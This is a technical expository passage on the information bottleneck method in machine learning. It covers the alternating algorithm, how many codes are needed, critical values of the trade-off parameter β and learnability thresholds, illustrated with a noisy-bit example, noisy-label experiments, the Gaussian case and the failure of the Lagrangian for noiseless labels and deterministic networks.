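The three are known as the self-consistent equations. In the last one, the prediction attached to a code is the average of the predictions for the inputs that produce it, weighted by how often they do. This form of average depends on the order of the two arguments in the divergence. Piran, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2020) swapped them in *The Dual Information Bottleneck* and obtained a geometric average instead.

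Armstrong (2026), in *Source-Side Sufficiency for the Information Bottleneck*, proves without calculus that inputs with the same label probabilities T = p(y|x) should share their codes. Replacing any encoder's code probabilities for each input with their average over all inputs with the same T preserves the relevant information. It also reduces the complexity by exactly I(X;Z|T), the information the code carries about the input beyond its label probabilities. The proof also covers continuous inputs and implies that replacing X with T leaves the information curve unchanged. Harremoës and Tishby sketched the idea in 2007 for variables with finitely many values.

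Armstrong's examples include the noisy bit with an arbitrary error rate and any number of irrelevant bits. With three irrelevant bits, the 16 inputs can be treated as two when finding the curve.

Armstrong also bounds the irrelevant detail, I(X;Z|T), that a nearly optimal encoder can retain. When β weights the compression term and the objective is within δ of its minimum, I(X;Z|T) is at most δ/β. With β = 0.5, an encoder within 0.01 bits of the minimum retains at most 0.02 bits of irrelevant detail. With β = 0.01, it could retain 1 bit. A small β selects the minimal representation in theory, but an optimiser that stops slightly short of the minimum may not find it.

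### The link to rate–distortion theory

Claude Shannon's rate–distortion theory, the standard account of lossy compression, addresses a similar problem. Given a distortion d(x,z), which measures the harm done by representing x as z, the goal is to find the lowest I(X;Z) that keeps the average distortion within a limit D. The solution has the same exponential form, p(z|x) ∝ p(z) exp[−d(x,z)/β]. However, somebody must choose d. Tishby and colleagues point out that nobody knows the right choice for speech, because it would depend on how the auditory system works and on the sounds a listener has heard before.

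In the bottleneck, the target determines the distortion measure. The divergence KL(p(y|x)‖p(y|z)) takes the place of d(x,z) in the formula for the encoder, and it is derived rather than assumed. Tishby and Zaslavsky note that its average is I(X;Y|Z), the relevant information that the encoder discards.

Unlike an ordinary distortion, which is fixed in advance, the bottleneck's distortion depends on p(y|z), and therefore on the encoder. Letting the codes be probability distributions over the labels makes the distortion fixed again, but then there are infinitely many possible codes. Agmon (2023), in *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation*, argues that this makes the bottleneck inherently infinite-dimensional even when X and Y take only a few values.

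The link also gives complexity a practical meaning as message length. Suppose a sender sees a long series of inputs and sends a message to a receiver, who must give probabilities for every label. If the receiver's average cross-entropy must be at most D, the shortest possible message length per input is the minimum of I(X;Z) over encoders with H(Y|Z) ≤ D. Armstrong derives this from an existing coding theorem for log-loss. He also shows that a sender who sees only T does as well as one who sees X, even for short series.

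Complexity is therefore the length of an efficient message, which can be much shorter than the entropy of the codes, H(Z), when the encoder is noisy. A variant called the deterministic bottleneck penalizes H(Z) instead. Its best encoder assigns each input to a single code, as *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) notes.

### The alternating algorithm

The self-consistent equations suggest a way to compute the encoder, which Tishby and colleagues adapted from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm of rate–distortion theory. It needs the full table of probabilities p(x,y), a price β, a number of codes and a starting encoder, usually a random one. It then repeats these steps:

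1. Compute how often each code occurs, p(z) = Σ_x p(x) p(z|x).
2. Compute which inputs each code stands for, p(x|z) = p(z|x) p(x)/p(z).
3. Compute the prediction for each code, p(y|z) = Σ_x p(y|x) p(x|z).
4. Compute the divergence between each input's label probabilities and each code's prediction.
5. Replace the encoder by p(z) exp(−divergence/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for each input add up to 1.

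The algorithm stops when the encoder no longer changes noticeably. In the noisy-bit example, a single round removes the three irrelevant bits, because step 5 uses only the label probabilities of each input.

To see why the procedure settles down, treat the code frequencies q(z) and the predictions r(y|z) as free choices, separate from the encoder, in the function

β Σ p(x) p(z|x) ln [p(z|x)/q(z)] − Σ p(x,y) p(z|x) ln r(y|z).

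For a given encoder, the function is smallest when q and r are the true frequencies and the true predictions, and it then equals the bottleneck objective. For given q and r, the encoder in step 5 minimizes the function. Each update therefore lowers the function or leaves it unchanged. Since the function cannot fall below zero, its values converge.

The alternating steps need not converge to the lowest possible value. Tishby and colleagues point out that the function is convex in each of its three arguments separately but not in all of them together. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Method* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wider family of objectives, where the steps never raise the objective but may miss the global minimum.

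The simplest trap is an encoder that ignores its input. All codes then have the same prediction, p(y), so step 5 returns the same encoder whatever the value of the Lagrange multiplier. In the noisy-bit example, an encoder that starts by copying the second bit becomes one that ignores its input after one round. Once two codes have the same prediction, they remain duplicates in every later round, so the starting encoder needs to give at least some codes different predictions.

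A common precaution is to run the procedure from several random starts and keep the best result. Another is annealing, which changes the weight on compression in small steps and starts each run from the previous solution. Tishby and colleagues proposed starting with a high weight and a single code, then lowering the weight so that codes split. According to Agmon, practitioners now commonly go the other way, from a detailed representation to coarser ones. Agmon's method follows the solution along the curve, using a differential equation for how the best encoder changes with the compression weight.

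The need to know p(x,y) is a more serious limitation. With 16 inputs and two labels, p(x,y) is a table of 32 probabilities, but nobody knows the joint distribution for photographs. Alomrani calls the assumption of a known joint distribution clearly invalid in machine learning. Neural network methods therefore estimate bounds on the Lagrangian's two terms from examples and optimise those bounds.

### How many codes are enough

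The user must also choose the number of codes. With too few, the algorithm can only reach a curve below the true one. Extra codes become duplicates or go unused, but they make each round slower.

Witsenhausen and Wyner showed in 1975 that for n inputs, n + 1 codes are always enough to reach every point of the curve. A 2003 paper claimed that n codes are enough, but Benger and colleagues found that it had confused the Lagrangian with the curve. For any value of the Lagrangian's multiplier, n codes are enough to minimise it. Where the curve has a straight stretch, however, a single value of the multiplier corresponds to many points, and n codes are guaranteed to reach only one of them.

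Their counterexample has three or more equally likely inputs. The label usually names the input correctly, and when it is wrong, all the wrong names are equally likely. The curve for these data starts with a straight stretch. To reach a point inside that stretch, the encoder must sometimes send a blank code that carries no information about the input, and otherwise use one code for each input, with some noise. With three inputs, the encoder thus needs four codes at low complexity but only three at high complexity. Oddly, stronger compression requires more codes here, because the encoder needs the blank one only when it has to mix two strategies.

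This left open the case of two inputs. In October 2026, Tang and Chen proved in *On the Cardinality of Optimal Representations in the Binary-Source Information Bottleneck* that two codes are then enough at every level of complexity, for any probabilities and any number of labels. They describe each code by a single number, the probability that the input was 1 given that code. For an optimal representation, all these numbers must minimize the same function. The function is concave on at most one interval, so it has at most two lowest points unless it is flat. If it is flat, one can construct a two-code solution directly. The argument fails for three inputs because codes are then points in a plane and can no longer be ordered along a line.

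Tang and Chen's theorem also applies to larger problems whose inputs have only two different lists of label probabilities, such as the noisy-bit example, because Armstrong's result reduces such problems to two inputs.

### The curve for the noisy-bit example

With the irrelevant bits out of the way, the encoder only has to represent the first bit, and two codes are enough. The best encoder flips the first bit with some probability a. Its output Z then differs from the label Y with probability

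q = 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a.

The optimality of flipping follows from an inequality that Wyner and Ziv proved in 1973 and called Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. *Generalizing Bottleneck Problems* (2018) uses the lemma to find the curve for biased bits as well. An encoder that copies the first bit 53.1 per cent of the time and otherwise sends a blank has the same complexity as flipping with a = 0.1, but it keeps only 0.282 bits of relevant information, compared with 0.320 for flipping.

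Write h(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u) for the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability u. All the bits involved are fair, so

I(X;Z) = ln 2 − h(a) and I(Z;Y) = ln 2 − h(q).

The derivative of h(u) is ln[(1 − u)/u], and q grows by 0.8 for each unit of a. The slope of the curve is the ratio of the two derivatives with respect to a:

β = 0.8 ln[(1 − q)/q] / ln[(1 − a)/a].

Agmon gives the same relation in the original convention, for any error rate. The table converts the information to bits.

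| Flip probability a | Price β | Complexity (bits) | Relevant information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 or more | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.119 | 0.075 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.278 | 0.173 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.531 | 0.320 |
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.919 | 0.506 |
| 0.001 | 0.25 | 0.989 | 0.528 |
| towards 0 | towards 0 | 1 | 0.531 |

The row for a = 0.1 satisfies the self-consistent equations. Suppose the first bit is 1, so that the label is 1 with probability 0.9. The label is 1 with probability 0.82 given the matching code and 0.18 given the other code. The divergences are 0.04 bits for the matching code and 1.79 bits for the other, a difference of 1.75 bits, or 1.21 nats. Dividing this by the Lagrange multiplier, 0.552, gives 2.20, the natural logarithm of 9. The input is therefore nine times as likely to receive the matching code as the other, as a flip probability of 0.1 requires.

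At this value of the multiplier, a noisy copy of the first bit gives an objective of 0.973 bits. Ignoring the input gives 1 bit, and copying the first bit exactly gives 1.021 bits. Lower is better, so the exact copy, which is the minimal sufficient representation, is worse here than ignoring the input, and the noisy copy is better than both.

In this example, one round of the algorithm replaces a by the value a′ that satisfies

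ln[(1 − a′)/a′] = 0.8 ln[(1 − q)/q] / β.

With a multiplier of 0.368 and a starting value of a = 0.3, successive rounds give 0.191, 0.086, 0.030, 0.014 and 0.011, close to the solution of 0.01. With a multiplier of 0.552 and the same start, a is still 0.186 after five rounds, far from the solution of 0.1. The second multiplier is closer to 0.64, where the best encoder begins to ignore the input. Agmon reports that the number of rounds grows sharply near such points, as do Piran and colleagues.

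Full sufficiency requires a = 0, and the formula gives a positive β for every a above zero, so only the limit β → 0 reaches it. The remaining loss becomes negligible well before that. When the flip probability a is small, it is roughly exp(−1.76/β). At β = 0.1, the encoder flips the first bit about once in 43 million inputs and loses less than a millionth of a bit of relevant information.

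## Critical values of the trade-off parameter

In the noisy-bit example, the best encoder keeps no information about its input whenever β is 0.64 or more, because any information it kept would increase the complexity term by more than it reduced the prediction term. The decoder then makes the same prediction for every input, although 0.531 bits of relevant information are available. The objective itself causes this underfitting. More data would not help, because the encoder is already optimal for the exact joint distribution.

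For β at or above 1, the same happens whatever the data. Chechik, Globerson and colleagues (2005), in *Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, derive this from the data processing inequality. Along the chain Y – X – Z, relevant information cannot exceed complexity, so

H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) = H(Y) − I(Z;Y) + β I(X;Z) ≥ H(Y) + (β − 1) I(X;Z).

When β ≥ 1, the right-hand side is at least H(Y), and an encoder that ignores its input attains this bound. At β = 1, an informative encoder can also attain it.

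The true threshold β₀ is usually lower, because the proof allows for every bit about the input being a full bit about the label. An informative encoder brings the Lagrangian below H(Y) exactly when β is smaller than its ratio I(Z;Y)/I(X;Z), so β₀ is the highest value that this ratio can reach or approach. In the noisy-bit example, an exact copy of the first bit has a ratio of 0.531. Flipping 10 per cent of the copied bits raises the ratio to 0.60, and flipping 40 per cent raises it to 0.638. The ratio is highest for encoders that retain almost no information about the input, because the information curve is concave and therefore steepest at the origin.

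*Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (Wu, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) calls data learnable at a given β if some encoder achieves a lower objective than one that ignores the input. Data learnable at one β are learnable at every smaller one, because lowering β reduces the objective of an informative encoder, while the objective of an encoder that ignores the input stays at H(Y). A single threshold therefore separates the values of β at which the data are learnable from those at which they are not.

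### Perturbing an encoder that ignores its input

To locate the threshold, Wu and colleagues start from an encoder that ignores its input, p(z|x) = p(z), and ask whether a small change can lower the objective. The argument, rewritten for an objective with β on the complexity, runs as follows:

1. Change the encoder to p(z|x) = p(z) + ε h(x) g(z). The function h determines how strongly each input responds, and g determines which codes become more or less likely. The values of g add up to zero, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
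2. To first order in ε, nothing happens. The first derivatives of I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) contain the logarithms of p(z|x)/p(z) and p(z|y)/p(z), and both logarithms are zero at the starting point. Ignoring the input is therefore a stationary point at every β.
3. To second order, I(X;Z) grows by (ε²/2) c Var[h(X)], where c = Σ g(z)²/p(z). The relevant information grows by (ε²/2) c Var(E[h(X)|Y]), where E[h(X)|Y] is the average of h over the inputs with a given label.
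4. The objective changes by (ε²/2) c {β Var[h(X)] − Var(E[h(X)|Y])}. This is negative if

β < Var(E[h(X)|Y]) / Var[h(X)].

The right-hand side, the threshold functional, is the share of the variance of h that the label explains. (Wu and colleagues state its reciprocal.) If any function of the input has a share above β, the encoder can lower the objective by starting to record that function. The largest share over all h is the square of the maximal correlation between X and Y.

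For the noisy bit, let h be +1 when the first bit is 1 and −1 when it is 0. Given the label, the average of h is +0.8 or −0.8. The variance of that average is 0.64 and the variance of h is 1, so the ratio is 0.64. No other h gives a higher ratio, because letting h vary with the three irrelevant bits would increase its variance without changing its average for either label.

The alternating algorithm shows the same threshold. When the encoder flips the first bit with a probability a close to one half, each round multiplies the small quantity 1 − 2a by 0.64/β. The encoder's weak dependence on the first bit therefore grows with every round if β is below 0.64 and shrinks if β is above it. Near the threshold the factor is close to 1, so the algorithm needs many rounds. Agmon, Benger and colleagues call this critical slowing down.

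The function h can be nonlinear. *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?* (Tavakoli and Bose, 2026) analyses a label that records whether two fair bits agree, with 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Neither bit alone correlates with the label, but h can record whether the two agree, so learning still begins below 0.64, as with the noisy bit.

Since the perturbation is small, the test can miss an informative encoder that lies further away. Suppose the input is a fair bit, and the label is always 0 when the input is 0 but is 0 or 1 with equal probability when the input is 1. The label then explains at most a third of the variance of any h. Now suppose an encoder very occasionally sends a special code, and only when the input is 0. Each time, the code conveys 1 bit about the input. It also shows that the label is 0, which had a probability of 3/4 beforehand, so it conveys log₂(4/3)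 = 0.415 bits about the label. For β between 0.333 and 0.415, ignoring the input is therefore a local minimum but not the best solution. In general, the squared maximal correlation is only a lower bound on β₀. According to Wu and colleagues, a 1998 paper claimed to prove the two equal, but Anantharam and colleagues found a counterexample in 2013.

### The conspicuous subset

Searching over all functions h is hard, so Wu and colleagues simplify the problem by setting h to 1 on some subset Ω of the inputs and to 0 elsewhere. The threshold functional then becomes

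[Σ p(y|Ω)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(Ω) − 1],

where the sum runs over the labels. They call the subset with the highest value the conspicuous subset. It gives a lower bound on β₀ and indicates what an encoder learns first. Such a subset is large, its inputs have predictable labels, and those labels are rare among the other inputs.

In the noisy-bit example, the eight inputs whose first bit is 1 give a value of 0.64/1, the exact threshold. The four inputs whose first two bits are 1 have equally predictable labels, but the value drops to 0.64/3, or 0.21, because the subset is half the size.

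When the input determines the label, the formula gives 1 for the set of all inputs with a particular label, so the threshold is at its maximum of 1. A threshold below 1 therefore indicates label noise or overlapping classes. Noise doesn't always lower the threshold, though. In the earlier example of the coin-tossing annotators, it is still 1 because no animal is labeled as a vehicle or vice versa. For two equally common classes with a fraction ρ of the labels flipped, the formula gives (1 − 2ρ)².

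Wu and colleagues also trained a network to represent h on all ten digits of MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The values of h formed two clusters, and the smaller one contained most of the images of the digit 1, so ones are the easiest digits to pick out when the penalty is just low enough for learning to begin.

### Experiments with noisy labels

In their main illustration, Wu and colleagues used only the zeros and ones of MNIST and flipped 20 per cent of the labels. They trained networks at many values of β on the variational bottleneck, a computable upper bound on the Lagrangian. Accuracy on the true labels stayed at chance for β above about 0.31 and rose sharply below it. The formula (1 − 2ρ)², with ρ = 0.2, predicts a threshold of 0.36. Too little network capacity could explain the gap, since a network that treats some distinguishable images alike has the same effect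 as overlapping classes. In line with this, networks with 128 units per hidden layer began to learn at a lower β than networks with 512.

The agreement was closer on synthetic data, where the inputs came from two clusters with practically no overlap. The last column of the table gives an estimate based on the conspicuous subset, using label probabilities from an ordinary classifier trained on the noisy labels.

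| Labels flipped | Predicted threshold | Observed start of learning | Estimate from a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.049 |
| 48% | 0.0016 | 0.0017 | 0.0034 |

With 48 per cent of the labels flipped, someone who tried only values of β between 0.01 and 1 would conclude that there was nothing to learn. The classifier-based estimate in that row is twice the correct value, but still in the right region. A competing method based on the same classifier gave 0.12, about 70 times the correct value.

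Wu and colleagues replaced 20 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and estimated a threshold of 0.954, which was also the highest β at which a network did better than guessing. This is surprisingly close to 1 for such noisy labels. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other nine classes, the formula would give about 0.6. But most of the noise swapped similar classes, such as cats with dogs and planes with ships, and fewer than 1 per cent of the vehicles received an animal label. Taking the four vehicle classes as the subset Ω gives a value of about 0.97. Near the threshold, an encoder can therefore benefit from separating vehicles from animals, well before it can tell cats from dogs.

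The close match on CIFAR-10 depended on how the networks were trained. From a random start, this architecture learned nothing unless β was below 0.4. Wu and colleagues therefore started every network at β = 0.01 and raised β to its target over 10,000 training steps. The networks then kept what they had learned for another 200,000 steps, even at values of β where they could not have learned it from scratch.

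A penalty on the information in the weights produces a transition of its own, which for random labels lies at β_w = 1.

### Later transitions

As β falls further, the best encoder can change qualitatively again. Wu and Fischer (2020), in *Phase Transitions for the Information Bottleneck in Representation Learning*, apply the perturbation argument to an encoder that has already learned something. For each code z, they take the inputs that produce it, weighted by how often they do, and find the function of the input and the function of the label that correlate most strongly within this group. The square of that correlation measures what the code has left out. A transition occurs when the largest such value over all codes equals β. When β is below that value, the encoder can lower the objective by splitting the code.

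Before any learning there is effectively one code, and the condition reduces to the squared maximal correlation between X and Y. After that, the information already in the codes is constant within each group and no longer contributes to the correlation. Each transition therefore adds a component of the relation between input and label that is uncorrelated with the components already learned. Wu and Fischer compare this to canonical correlation analysis, which also finds components one at a time, starting with the strongest, but is limited to linear ones, while the components here can be nonlinear.

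The noisy bit has no second transition. At β = 0.552 the best encoder flips the first bit 10 per cent of the time, and the squared correlation left within each code is 0.39. Since 0.39 is below β, splitting a code would not help, nor would it at any lower β.

Wu and Fischer conjecture that a problem with k labels has at most k − 1 transitions, because the most beneficial changes to the encoder treat inputs with the same label alike. This limit seems too low if every qualitative change in the encoder counts as a transition. Nikolaou's task has only two labels, with more noise for even numbers than for odd ones. When β falls below 0.5, the encoder begins to record which half of the range the number is in. Once it does this reliably, the squared correlation left within each half is 0.0196, so the encoder goes through a second transition at a β of about 0.02, where it starts to distinguish even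 from odd numbers.

To find transitions without training a network at every β, Wu and Fischer first train an ordinary classifier to estimate p(y|x). They then choose a β, compute the best encoder with the alternating algorithm, and measure the largest squared correlation that remains. They use that value as the next β and repeat until β stops changing, which marks a transition. They then lower β slightly to search for the next one.

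On a toy problem with three inputs and three labels, the method found both transitions exactly. On four MNIST digits with different amounts of label noise, it predicted three transitions after the first digit was learned, and the networks learned the digits with the most reliable labels first. They learned the digit with the noisiest labels earlier than predicted, which Wu and Fischer suggest may be due to the gap between the true objective and the bound they used for training.

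They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent label noise, each at a different β. As β fell, complexity, relevant information and accuracy rose in several visible steps. The method predicted nine transitions. It placed the start of learning accurately, found several of the early steps, and predicted no transition between 0.83 and 0.62, where complexity and relevant information grew steadily. It seems to have missed some later steps. In one stretch ending near β = 0.5, accuracy fell even though the penalty was weakening, and both ends of that stretch coincided with predicted transitions.

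### Gaussian variables

If the input and the target are jointly Gaussian, all the critical values have a simple formula. Chechik and colleagues use two covariance matrices, Σ_x for the input and Σ_x|y for the variation that remains in the input when the target is known. Let λ₁ ≤ λ₂ ≤ … be the eigenvalues of Σ_x|y Σ_x⁻¹, with left eigenvectors v₁, v₂, and so on. Each eigenvector defines a weighted sum of the input's components, v_i·X. The eigenvalue λ_i is the fraction of this sum's variance that remains when the target is known. It lies between 0 and 1, and the critical values are

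β_i = 1 − λ_i.

The formula follows the same rule as the threshold functional, since 1 − λ_i is the share of the variance that the target explains. For Gaussian data, linear functions of the input are enough.

The best representation consists of the sums whose critical value is above β, each multiplied by a factor α_i and with independent noise of variance 1 added. The factor satisfies

α_i² = (1 − λ_i − β) / (β λ_i r_i),

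where r_i is the variance of v_i·X. At the critical value the factor is zero, and it grows continuously as β falls. As Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out, the number of components therefore jumps, although the two information terms change smoothly.

Chechik and colleagues plot the information curve for eigenvalues of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The critical values are 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, so at β = 0.4 the representation has two components. By their formulas, it retains 1.88 bits about the first and 0.29 bits about the second. In another of their examples, the target explains 5 per cent of the variance of the best weighted sum. The critical value is therefore 0.05, so the best encoder ignores the input at β = 0.067 but uses it at β = 0.01.

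*Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (2023) finds the same critical values when Rényi or Jeffreys information replaces Shannon's mutual information, although the best encoders differ.

### Choosing β

The threshold sets an upper limit on the useful values of β. Since it can be anywhere between 1 and nearly 0, it makes sense to space trial values evenly on a logarithmic scale. Wu and colleagues suggest estimating the limit beforehand by training an ordinary classifier and, for each class, sorting the examples by the predicted probability of that class. They then find the cut-off for each class at which the examples above it give the highest value of the subset formula, and the highest value over all classes is the estimate. Between two transitions, changing β only alters how precisely the encoder records the components it already has, so trial values on either side of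 each transition are the most informative.

A real network may stop learning well below the theoretical threshold. Tavakoli and Bose trained variational models on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at eight values of β. CIFAR-10's original labels contain little noise, so the theoretical threshold should be close to 1. But accuracy fell from 58 per cent at β = 0.005 to 27 per cent at 0.26 and 10 per cent, no better than guessing, at 0.5. They also trained a classifier without any penalty, froze it, and fitted a small noisy encoder to its output for each β. This version reached 29 per cent at β = 0.5.

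However, the alternative did not solve the optimisation problem any better. At β = 0.5, its cross-entropy plus β times its measured complexity is 2.30 nats on the test images, the same as guessing would give. With this much data and networks of this size, learning anything at that β barely improves the objective. The two methods also retain different amounts of information at the same β, so it is fairer to compare them at equal complexity. At complexities above about 3 nats, the ordinary variational models had the lower cross-entropy when each network was trained on a single image collection.

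By freezing the classifier, Tavakoli and Bose tried the eight values of β with about an eighth of the arithmetic operations and half the time of separate training runs. The Gaussian case motivates the method, because β changes the factors α_i there but not the directions v_i. Tavakoli and Bose also describe a "flexible" variational bottleneck from 2025, which trains one network without β and then introduces β through a rescaling formula. Its guarantee applies to an approximation of the classification objective. *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* (2025) instead follows the curve with a differential equation, as Agmon's method does. Solving that equation requires inverting the objective's matrix of second derivatives, which becomes singular at a critical value.

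These methods make the curve easier to explore but leave the user to choose a point on it. Other recent work tries to automate the choice. Tavakoli and Bose cite a "β-free" bottleneck from 2026 that addresses the tuning of β, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow* (2025) uses an adaptive β. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) applies a variant of Learn Then Test to the bottleneck. Learn Then Test treats each candidate setting as a hypothesis and uses held-out data to select settings that meet a stated requirement with high probability. The user still has to state the requirement, such as how much relevant information the representation must retain.

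## Why the Lagrangian fails for noiseless labels and deterministic networks

Choosing β carefully makes sense only if different values give different representations. When the input determines the label, as in most image benchmarks, nearly all values give the same one. Ordinary neural networks pose a separate problem because they add no noise to their layers. The complexity of their representations is therefore often infinite or constant, so training cannot reduce it gradually.

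### A curve made of two straight lines

Suppose the target in the noisy-bit example is an exact copy of the first bit. Relevant information can then exceed neither the complexity, by the data processing inequality, nor H(Y) = 1 bit. An encoder that sends the first bit with probability R, and a blank otherwise, has a complexity of R bits and R bits of relevant information. The information curve is therefore

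F(R) = min{R, 1},

a line of slope 1 up to a corner at 1 bit, and flat from there on. On the rising part, the objective H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z) equals 1 − (1 − β)R. On the flat part it equals βR. This leaves four cases:

- For β between 0 and 1, the minimum is at the corner. The best encoder copies the first bit, whether β is 0.01 or 0.99.
- At β = 1, all points on the rising part tie.
- Above β = 1, the best encoder ignores the input.
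- At β = 0, all points on the flat part tie.

*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the same happens whenever the label is a function of the input, with H(Y) in place of 1 bit. Armstrong obtains this result by replacing the input with its label probabilities, which in this case are equivalent to the label. The encoder then compresses Y to predict Y, so each bit it keeps is a full bit of relevant information.

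Almost any β yields the corner, which is convenient for someone who wants that solution. But no value of β singles out a representation that gives up some prediction for more compression.

A little label noise hardly helps. If one label in a thousand is wrong in the noisy-bit example, the best encoder at β = 0.9 still has a complexity of 0.988 bits. The rest of the curve, down to zero complexity, corresponds to β between 0.9 and 0.996. Kolchinsky and colleagues prove more generally that if the data are within a small distance ε of noiseless, the solution at any fixed β between 0 and 1 lies within a multiple of ε log(1/ε) of the corner. The multiple grows as β approaches 0 or 1.

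Noisy labels also become noiseless in a training set where no input occurs twice, since each input has only one recorded label. On the earlier training set of 16 distinct inputs, an encoder that outputs every recorded label, right or wrong, as the lookup table does, has a complexity of at most 1 bit and leaves no uncertainty about the labels. Copying the first bit also has a complexity of 1 bit, but it gets the flipped labels wrong. If the encoder can be any function, memorising the noise therefore scores better on the Lagrangian than learning the rule at every β between 0 and 1. Only a restriction on the encoder, or on how training finds it, can prevent this overfitting.

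### Encoders that reveal the label at random

The second caveat is also based on the encoder that sends the label or a blank. Kolchinsky and colleagues use a close variant, which outputs the label with probability α and 0 otherwise. One can generate its output from X and a coin toss, or from Y and a coin toss, so applying the data processing inequality both ways gives I(X;Z) = I(Z;Y). The encoder therefore lies on the rising part of the curve for every α. It is optimal, but it compresses only by sometimes discarding the label.

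One might have hoped for something more interesting from a compressed representation, such as a grouping of similar classes. Consider four equally common classes: border collies, golden retrievers, teapots and coffeepots. Each of these encoders has a complexity of 1 bit and contains 1 bit of relevant information:

- one that reports only "dog" or "pot",
- one that puts collies with teapots and retrievers with coffeepots,
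- one that reports the exact class half the time and a blank otherwise.

The bottleneck does not favor merging similar classes over dissimilar ones, because noiseless labels contain no information about which classes are alike. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between "certainly a collie" and "certainly a retriever" is infinite, as it is between "certainly a collie" and "certainly a teapot". In Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, the label noise provided this information about similarity.

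The third caveat concerns the layers of a deep network. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested that early layers keep more relevant information and later layers give some of it up for compression. Fano's inequality limits such a trade-off. For a network with error rate e on k classes, the last layer satisfies

H(Y|Z) ≤ h(e) + e log(k − 1),

where h(e) is the entropy of a bit that is 1 with probability e. With no errors the right-hand side is zero, so the last layer, and hence every earlier one, contains all of H(Y). Later layers can still discard irrelevant detail. With ten classes and an error rate of 1 per cent, the layers can differ by at most 0.11 bits of relevant information, out of 3.32 bits if the classes are equally common.

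### Squaring the complexity

Kolchinsky and colleagues propose a simple repair for the first caveat, which is to penalise the square of the complexity:

H(Y|Z) + β I(X;Z)².

The minimum now lies where F′(R) = 2βR. The right side is the penalty on each additional bit, and it grows with R. Since the slope F′(R) never increases, the two sides can be equal at only one value of R, even where the curve is straight. For the noiseless bit, F′(R) = 1 on the rising part, so the solution is R = 1/(2β) as long as this is below 1 bit. The best encoder keeps half a bit at β = 1 and a quarter of a bit at β = 2.

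Squaring also handles straight stretches that have other causes. Kolchinsky and colleagues cite a 2003 lemma that the curve bends everywhere if every label is possible for every input. Benger and colleagues' counterexample meets this condition, but its curve still has a straight stretch, so the lemma is wrong as Kolchinsky and colleagues state it.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested both penalties on MNIST with a network whose bottleneck had two units with Gaussian noise. For each β they trained it 20 times and kept the best run. The ordinary Lagrangian produced only three kinds of solution: about 8 nats of complexity at β = 0, the corner at ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for small positive β, and zero complexity above β ≈ 0.45. In theory the switch to zero should occur at β = 1. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation. *Neural Estimation of the Information Bottleneck Based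 on a Mapping Approach* (2025), which uses a different estimator with a fixed multiplier, also reports MNIST solutions clustered near the corner.

With the squared penalty, the network formed ten clusters of digits at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. Varying β therefore explores the curve, but not at the points the formula predicts. At β = 0.5 the best complexity is 1 nat, but the network put eight of the digits in one cluster and gave the 1 and the 7 a cluster each, which conveys only about 0.64 nats about the digit. At β = 0.2 all ten digits should stay separate according to the formula, but the network formed only six clusters. The groupings were also arbitrary, as the second caveat suggests, and other runs at the same β merged different digits.

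Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, prove that the square is one of many functions that work. Any increasing and strictly convex function u of the complexity will do, and the multiplier that selects complexity R is

β = F′(R)/u′(R).

For noiseless labels, F′(R) is 1 on the rising part, so one can compute the multiplier for a desired complexity in advance. The exponential u(R) = exp(ηR) is more practical than the square because all its useful multipliers lie in a finite range, whereas the square's extend to infinity. If u is too close to a straight line, the original Lagrangian's problem returns. If it grows too fast, very different multipliers give nearly the same complexity.

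Rodríguez Gálvez and colleagues use this last effect. They choose a target complexity R* and penalise exp(η(R − R*)) with a large η, which makes the penalty negligible below the target and very large above it. With η = 200 and a target of 2 bits, the formula gives 2.01 bits at β = 0.001 and 1.97 bits at β = 1, so a thousandfold error in the multiplier hardly matters and one training run can replace a search. On MNIST, their networks came close to the target at different multipliers. With the squared penalty, relevant information fell in jumps as β rose, and the jumps matched changes in the number of clusters. More recently, *Stable and Convexified Information Bottleneck Optimization via Symbolic Continuation and Entropy-Regularized Trajectories* uses a convex complexity term to try to remove the abrupt changes at critical values.

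These functions determine how much information the encoder keeps, but they do not affect the second caveat. At each complexity, the encoder that reveals the label at random still does as well as any other.

### Infinite or piecewise-constant complexity

So far the encoder could be any rule p(z|x). Training a deterministic network only adjusts its weights, and the complexity term can stay infinite as they change. For example, suppose the input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the network is a single sigmoid unit, Z = σ(wX). Unless w = 0, Z determines X exactly, and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. The objective is therefore infinite for every β > 0 and every weight except zero, where the unit ignores its input.

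In *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove that if the input has a continuous component with a suitably regular density, the complexity is infinite for almost every choice of weights in networks with sigmoid, tanh or leaky ReLU units. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative numbers by a small constant and leaves positive ones unchanged.) Their analysis assumes that the joint distribution is known, so the problem does not come from a shortage of data. The theorem need not hold for ordinary ReLU units, which set all negative numbers to zero and can therefore map a whole range of inputs to one value.

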